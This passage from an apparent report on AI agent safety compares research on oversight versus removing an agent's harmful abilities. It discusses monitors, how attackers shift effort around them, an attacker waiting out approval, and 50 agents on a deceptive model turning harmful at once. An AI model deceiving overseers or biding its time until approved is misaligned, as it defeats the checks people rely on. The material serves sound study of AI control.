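A model's limited capabilities work differently from the safeguards that a company can trade. They lower the risk whatever the model's aims are, so doubts about tests of good behaviour have less effect on a safety argument based on them. That argument weakens when the next model is more capable, even if the tests and oversight stay the same. A company that cut its supervision because today's model couldn't do much harm would have to restore it, or find another safeguard, before upgrading.

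### The case for prevention over detection

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, are more sceptical of oversight. They are economists at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and presents their own views. Their starting formula, like the residual-risk equation, is a product, in which expected harm equals the probability of a harmful action times its severity times how far the damage can spread. They conclude that when harm is irreversible, nothing can substitute for prevention, meaning removing or restricting the agent's ability to cause it.

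Much of that conclusion depends on the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action. The assumption holds for review after the fact and for a live monitor that is slower than the agent, but not where the system waits for an engineer's decision before it deletes anything. The value of that kind of oversight still depends on how many harmful requests the engineer would catch.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that detection can push an attacker towards more damaging targets. They assume that the attacker's total effort is fixed. Suppose someone makes 100 attempts a month to misuse the operations agent, 80 aimed at settings that the company can restore and 20 at data that it can't. A new monitor stops every attack on the settings. If the attacker moves all the effort to the data, the company faces 100 attempts a month at irreversible damage, up from 20. If the attacker gives up on the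 blocked attacks instead, that number stays at 20 and the monitor is a clear gain.

They add that once a company deletes a dangerous ability from its system, attackers can't use it however capable they become, whereas a detector has to keep improving to match them. They also warn that agents built on the same underlying model share its weaknesses, so adding more of them doesn't spread the risk. If 50 of a company's agents run on a deceptive model, all 50 may turn harmful at once.

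The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting the model to real data its central open problem. The paper therefore gives a reason to prefer prevention under certain conditions, but a company can't use it to decide how to divide its budget. Srivastava and Sah recommended shifting money towards oversight in highly automated systems, but they started from different conditions.

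| | Source of failures | Can oversight act in time? | Recommended emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Sah | Failures at a given rate, with no opponent | Yes, for a share of them | Oversight, where automation is high |
| Singh | An attacker who waits for approval | Yes, after some failures | Inspection that can end the deployment |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Irreversible harm, including from an attacker who shifts effort | No | Removing the ability to do harm |

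Prevention in this sense is containment, which doesn't give test results any more weight. It fits Singh's theorem well. If the agent cannot delete a customer database, v for that kind of harm is zero, and an attacker has nothing to wait for.

The company can't remove every ability this way, because an operations agent that can't restart services would be of little use. But a wrong restart does limited damage, so the company can accept finding a few before it stops the agent. It could remove the agent's permission to delete databases, let it keep restarting services, and check a random sample of the restarts for as long as the agent is in use.
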